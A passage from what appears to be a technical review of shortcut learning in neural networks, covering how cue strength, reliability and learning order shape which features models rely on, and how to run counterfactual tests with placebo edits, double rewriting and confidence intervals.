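Availability is hard to measure outside artificial data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls it "much harder to uniquely define mathematically" than predictivity. If an available cue is just one that networks use, availability can't explain why they use it. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the cues' strengths before training. Lim and colleagues find that shortcuts in Waterbirds and in photographs of celebrities match the kernel better than the true labels do, but they chose those shortcuts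 by looking at a trained network's predictions.

### Texture, shape or colour, whichever is larger

Signal strength may also explain why studies of texture and shape disagree. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) used ten simple objects: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class contained a different pair of objects, and the conflict images combined objects from different classes. A ResNet-18 preferred the objects that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest objects and trained new networks, the order reversed, and neither texture, shape nor colour had a general advantage.

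Noise lowered a cue's rank. The network relied less on the blue circle when its hue varied, when its colour was closer to the green circle's, or when it was missing from some images of its class.

Wolff and Wolff then returned to pictures such as the cat with elephant skin, in which the texture also covers the background. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 21% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Making the background white raised this to 66%, and also halving the object's width and height raised it to 88%. Shrinking an object this way halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. The network was the same throughout, so its apparent ranking of the two cues depended on the test pictures.

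Pixel counts do not directly explain the card-sorting result, because the colour and shape belonged to the same object. Counting the pixels that change with the cue might work better. A new colour changes the whole object, while a new size or angle mainly changes its edges. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses a related measure and reports that networks first learn the cues that account for most of the variance in the raw images. In its images of red and green digits, colour accounted for 25% of that variance.

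### Reliability, early or late

Park and colleagues propose that a cue gains its rank by being reliable while the network is forming its rule, but their largest comparison varies reliability, not timing. They froze the weights of trained networks and trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal activity. The images were digits or small photographs of objects from CIFAR-10, with textures added to both. The table gives the percentage of conflict images that the classifier assigned to the correct class and, after the slash, to the texture's class.

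| Texture matches the class during training | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9 / 5.1 | 56.9 / 4.9 |
| 25% | 56.8 / 9.0 | 55.2 / 9.9 |
| 50% | 50.5 / 17.4 | 50.8 / 18.3 |
| 75% | 38.3 / 31.3 | 44.9 / 29.3 |
| 100% | 0.5 / 97.5 | 11.4 / 85.5 |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.8 / 79.6 | 5.6 / 77.3 |

Most of the collapse comes between 75% and 100%. At 75%, a quarter of the training images are still conflict inputs, which penalise a classifier for following the texture, but at 100% there are none. Degrading the images did not help, because the texture still predicted the class.

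Availability mattered too. With a perfectly reliable texture, the classifiers got 28% of the CIFAR-10 conflict images right when the texture was faint and 8% when it was strong.

In one test of timing, small convolutional networks first learned digits whose texture matched the class 25%, 75% or 100% of the time, then made one pass through data in which texture was a strong cue. Afterwards they classified 63%, 13% and 3% of conflict images correctly, respectively, so their early training still mattered. In the earlier test with textured photographs, one pass removed most of the benefit, so making a cue unreliable early in training seems to delay the shortcut more than it fixes the final order of cues.

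### A strong trace inside the network is not a high rank

A network's internal activity can give a misleading picture of which cues outrank others, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a network to compute two properties of a list of ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each property had its own output, so neither could outrank the other, and the network learned both perfectly.

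The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property explained. The easy property explained far more, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed only in the easy property. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network did not use the hard property.

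Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first. The gap vanished when the researchers also counted every pattern of the four entries as part of the hard property's trace.

Measuring how well a classifier can read each cue from the network's activity would not rank the cues either. Here the classifier could read both perfectly, since the network's own output layer already does. Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that colour was easier to read than shape is therefore weak evidence that colour would determine the network's answer when the two cues conflict.

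### Orders that may come from human text

Many of the earlier cases fit a preference for simple, available cues. Networks relied on word overlap in sentence inference and on the opponent's paddle in Pong, and they missed the benefits rule's condition on distance and type of patient. Predictivity also matters, as the experiments with different pneumonia rates at two hospitals showed.

Availability might explain why a label can outweigh content in a language model's judgments, since recognising the word "expert" is easier than assessing a long explanation. But it doesn't explain why "expert" outranks "unknown source", or "educated" outranks "uneducated", because the labels in each pair appear in the same place and are about equally easy to read. These preferences more likely come from the models' training text, in which people usually treat experts as more trustworthy. The experiments on judges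 changed only the prompt, so they can't confirm this.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests how the two kinds of explanation might fit together. Training on varied data leaves structure in the weights that makes some complex rules easier to learn afterwards. "Prefer the expert" may therefore be a simple rule for a model trained on a lot of human text, though not for an untrained network.

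Simplicity can explain a judge's preference only if some preferences are simpler than others. To test this explanation, researchers could train one copy of the judge to prefer experts and another to prefer unknown sources, using texts of equal quality, and count the examples each copy needs. If both copies needed the same number, simplicity would not explain why the original judge preferred experts.

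## Checks that a counterfactual test needs

In many of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which cue to test because they had planted it. Someone who tests a finished model usually has only suspicions. A test of suspected cues can follow these steps:

1. List the cues that might predict the answer, including the one the intended rule uses.
2. For each cue, build edits that change it in both directions and in more than one way.
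3. Check that each edit changed the target cue and nothing else that matters.
4. Measure the flip rate, and compare it with that of an edit that should have no effect.
5. Put the cues that have an effect into conflict, two at a time.
6. Repeat the test on networks from several training runs, if possible.

A counterfactual test can mislead even when a tester follows all the steps. The edit may change more than the intended feature, or the edited input may be so unlike the training data that the output reflects that difference rather than which feature the network relies on.

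### Listing cues and building edits

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the early steps of a counterfactual test for language models that decide on job, loan and university applications. They looked for cues that influence a decision without appearing as a justification in the model's reasoning. A second language model reads 30 applications and suggests properties that might matter. It doesn't see the decisions, so it can't tailor its suggestions to chance patterns in them. For each property, the program then edits hundreds or thousands of applications, making one version of each that stresses the property and one that lacks it. Another model discards properties whose edits introduce other changes. The search found known cues such as gender and race, but also Spanish fluency and formal writing.

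The size of an effect depends on how the tester makes the edit. Some edits signalled gender through pronouns, others through a first name ("Neil" or "Neila") or a phrase such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring, four versions of the gender test gave significant results, all favouring women by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points. A tester who used only one of these versions would have reported its figure as the effect of gender.

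Counting flips in each direction separately also helps. When an application mentioned a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loans, or about 93 of 2,500. The p-value that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 toward approval and 130 toward rejection, so most of the flips cancelled out. A model that merely reacts to any change of wording should flip about equally often in both directions, which would not produce this imbalance. However, the imbalance could still come from a side effect that always accompanies the edit.

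Testing many cues produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 20 cues that have no effect gives one significant result on average. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of cues, so for 20 cues it is 0.25%.

Checking the edits is harder to automate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits to chatbot answers may sometimes alter useful content or leave the shortcut in place. As with the redrawn X-rays, such faults can make a model's dependence on the shortcut look larger or smaller than it is. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discard edited photographs if the cue is still present or the editing is conspicuous. They also discard photographs if removing the cue hardly changed the classifier's output. This second filter suits their study of how a cue's influence spreads through a network's layers, but a tester who used it could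 not estimate how often the classifier relies on the cue.

### Placebo edits

Even a clean edit changes some words or pixels, and many models react to small changes of any kind. A *placebo edit* changes about as much of the input as the real edit but leaves the target cue unchanged.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When the researchers only paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure does not by itself show that gender affects the model's diagnoses.

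A placebo paraphrase has to change the same share of tokens as the real edit. For one question about patient care, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore have a language model try up to 50 paraphrases of each prompt to match the real edit's share.

Position can matter too. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents. Adding supporting passages lengthens the input by about 57 tokens on average, and deleting unhelpful ones shortens it by about 451. The placebo edits therefore either insert an equal number of passages that don't support the answer, or replace unhelpful passages with other material of the same length in the same place.

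A counterfactual test needs a placebo edit, such as a matched paraphrase, because repeating the same question shows only how much the answers vary at random. Yang and colleagues tested edits to patients' gender and writing style in 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit changed the answers more than random variation did in 14 combinations, but in only two of those 14 did it also change them more than a matched paraphrase did.

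A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one, so it also needs an edit that must change the answers. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. Two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, so the method can detect a strong effect. It may miss a moderate one, because these experiments used only 100 patient descriptions. If a placebo flips 10% of answers, the real edit would have to flip roughly 24% to pass the strict threshold for multiple tests, assuming that the two kinds of flip are unrelated. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the required percentage further.

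### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a tester edits a cue in 200 inputs and 46 answers flip, or 23%. A placebo edit to 200 other inputs flips 18 answers, or 9%. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.036

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.036 ≈ 0.07 to 0.21

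The interval, about 7 to 21 points, excludes zero, so the cue edit very probably flips more answers than the placebo. But reporting only the 23% would overstate the cue's effect, because some of those answers would probably have flipped after any edit of that size.

Applying both edits to the same 200 inputs usually gives a more precise result. Suppose 12 answers flip after either edit, 34 only after the cue edit and 6 only after the placebo. The totals are still 46 and 18, but the interval for the difference narrows to about 8 to 20 points. This happens because some inputs have answers that flip easily whatever the edit, and the comparison no longer depends on which group those inputs fall into.

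For DeepSeek-R1, the same arithmetic gives a difference of 0.8 points between 14.9% and 14.1%, with an interval of about −2 to +4 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Any excess in the flip rate for the gender swap over that for a paraphrase is therefore probably small, but the experiment doesn't show that gender has no effect. Even if the flip rates were equal, the direction of the changes could differ, for example if the paraphrases moved answers at random while the gender swap always moved them towards less treatment.

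### Rewriting twice

A placebo edit works only if its side effects resemble those of the real edit. This is hard to arrange with a language model, which often cleans up other properties of a text when told to change one. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels these side effects by rewriting each text twice.

They tested whether a reward model cares if a film review starts with a vowel, which it presumably doesn't. They added typing errors only to reviews that did start with one. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change its first letter, and rewrote the result to change it back. One review began "It wsa great", then "Great to see", then "It was great":

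| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that a vowel costs 2 points. In fact the typing errors cost 2 points, and GPT-4o had corrected them without being asked. Both rewrites lack the errors, so comparing them gives the right answer, zero. For a text y that has the property, with R for the reward model's score, the estimated effect is

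R(rewrite of the rewrite of y) − R(rewrite of y)

For a text that lacks the property, the two terms swap places. As the researchers added more typing errors, the average of this estimate over many reviews stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. The first is that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction. If GPT-4o added exclamation marks when it made a review positive but not when it made one negative, the marks would appear in only one of the two texts and their effect would not cancel. The second is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the property. If politeness affected a reward model's score only in sloppy text, comparing two tidy rewrites would not detect the effect.

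When Reber and colleagues compared reward models' average scores for long and short answers, length seemed to matter much more than when they used double rewriting. Some of the preference for length that other studies report may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

### When the edited input is strange

Delzer and Bender point out that a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data is highly unpredictable. Removing a cue is especially risky, because something has to take its place. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares ways of removing words from a sentence. Replacing the numbers that represent a word with zeros made BERT up to 10 percentage points less accurate on a sentiment test than replacing the word with a placeholder. The same amount of text was missing in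 both cases, so the choice of replacement caused the gap. The paper recommends also training the network on inputs with missing words, so that they are familiar to it. But this produces a new network, which may rely on different cues from the original.

In images too, crude replacement values push the input far from the training data and bias the classifier, according to *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021). An image generator can fill the gap more realistically, but it may infer the missing part from its surroundings and restore it. The classifier's output then doesn't change, and the tester wrongly concludes that the cue has no effect. The paper's replacements are meant to look like ordinary data while being as unrelated as possible to what they replace.

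Conflict inputs are unfamiliar by definition, so a network's answer may change because the input is strange and not because the network relies on the edited cue. Simplifying the task, as in Pong with a motionless opponent, rules out added difficulty as the cause but not unfamiliarity. The tester can look for reliance on the cue by checking which answers the network changes to. If a network with ten possible answers is only reacting to unfamiliarity, its changed answers should scatter over the other nine, whereas a network that relies on the cue changes to the answer the cue indicates. Some networks may also default to one answer on unfamiliar inputs, so the tester should set the cue to several values and check that the answers follow it.

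### Conflicts between cues and repeated training

A cue can pass all these checks and still rank low. Ranking six cues takes 30 conditions, because there are 15 pairs and each pair is tested with the two cues' values assigned both ways. The results hold only for the cue strengths and contexts tested. A tester also needs to run a suppression test alongside the conflict inputs, because the cue that determines the output in a conflict may not be the one the network relies on most for ordinary inputs.

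To draw conclusions about a training method, the tester has to repeat the training with different seeds and count each network, not each input, as one observation. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so they can draw conclusions only about the version they tested.

### A planted patch

Testing a network before and after it learns a planted cue can show whether its answers change merely because the edited inputs look strange. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then trained them further with a faint patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of every car photograph. When they added the patch to 9,000 test photographs of other things, the networks changed their answers on 33.5% of them, averaged over five training seeds. This is a *shortcut sensitivity* of 0.335, compared with 0.012 before the training with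 patches. The patch had little effect on the networks before they learned to use it, so its strangeness can't explain the result.

The researchers next tried to weaken the shortcut with a small number of new training examples. Half were clean photographs of cars, and half were relevant counterexamples, which were correctly labeled photographs of other things with the patch. One control used the same photographs without the patch, and another used random photographs. All three conditions also included a large sample of ordinary training images. The table shows how much the sensitivity fell from 0.335.

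| New examples | With patch | Same photographs, no patch | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

Training on 50 relevant counterexamples reduced the sensitivity by 0.234, to about 0.101. Training on the same photographs without the patch reduced it to 0.248, and training on random photographs reduced it to 0.243, so more than a third of the drop would have happened with any further training of this kind. The patch itself accounts for a drop of about 0.146, with a 95% interval of 0.120 to 0.177. Without these two controls, the whole drop would seem to come from the counterexamples.

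All five seeds gave a result in the same direction, so the p-value is 0.03125 (1/32), the lowest this test can produce with five seeds. The counterexamples also raised accuracy on cars without the patch from 48.3% to 80.5%, but they did not remove the shortcut, since 0.101 is still well above 0.012.

Zhang and colleagues chose the patch's strength so that the networks would clearly depend on the patch, so the sensitivity of 0.335 doesn't measure how strong such shortcuts usually are. Their measure counts every changed answer, not only changes to "car". The networks with a sensitivity of 0.012 had trained for less time, so a network trained equally long without patches would have been a fairer comparison.

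### Cues that nobody thought to vary

Zhang and colleagues knew about the patch because they had added it, and they stress that their method can't discover unknown errors. No test of this kind can, because if the list in the first step leaves out a cue, no edit varies that cue on purpose. Every result may then look reassuring even if the network relies on the missing cue.

Explanation methods, which try to show what a network relied on, could extend the list, but the evidence that they can find unknown shortcuts is mixed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image sets and tested three kinds of explanation, including importance maps. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially for shortcuts that were hard to see, such as a blurred background.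 Importance maps could also suggest a shortcut in a network that didn't use one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

Language models can suggest cues that people would overlook. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing. Such a search covers more cues than a person's list, but only those that the language model can put into words.

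A tester can look for signs that the list of cues is incomplete by neutralising every cue on it, including the one the intended rule uses. If the network still does better than chance, it must be using a cue that isn't on the list. A score at chance is less informative, because a missing cue may work only in combination with one the tester has neutralised.
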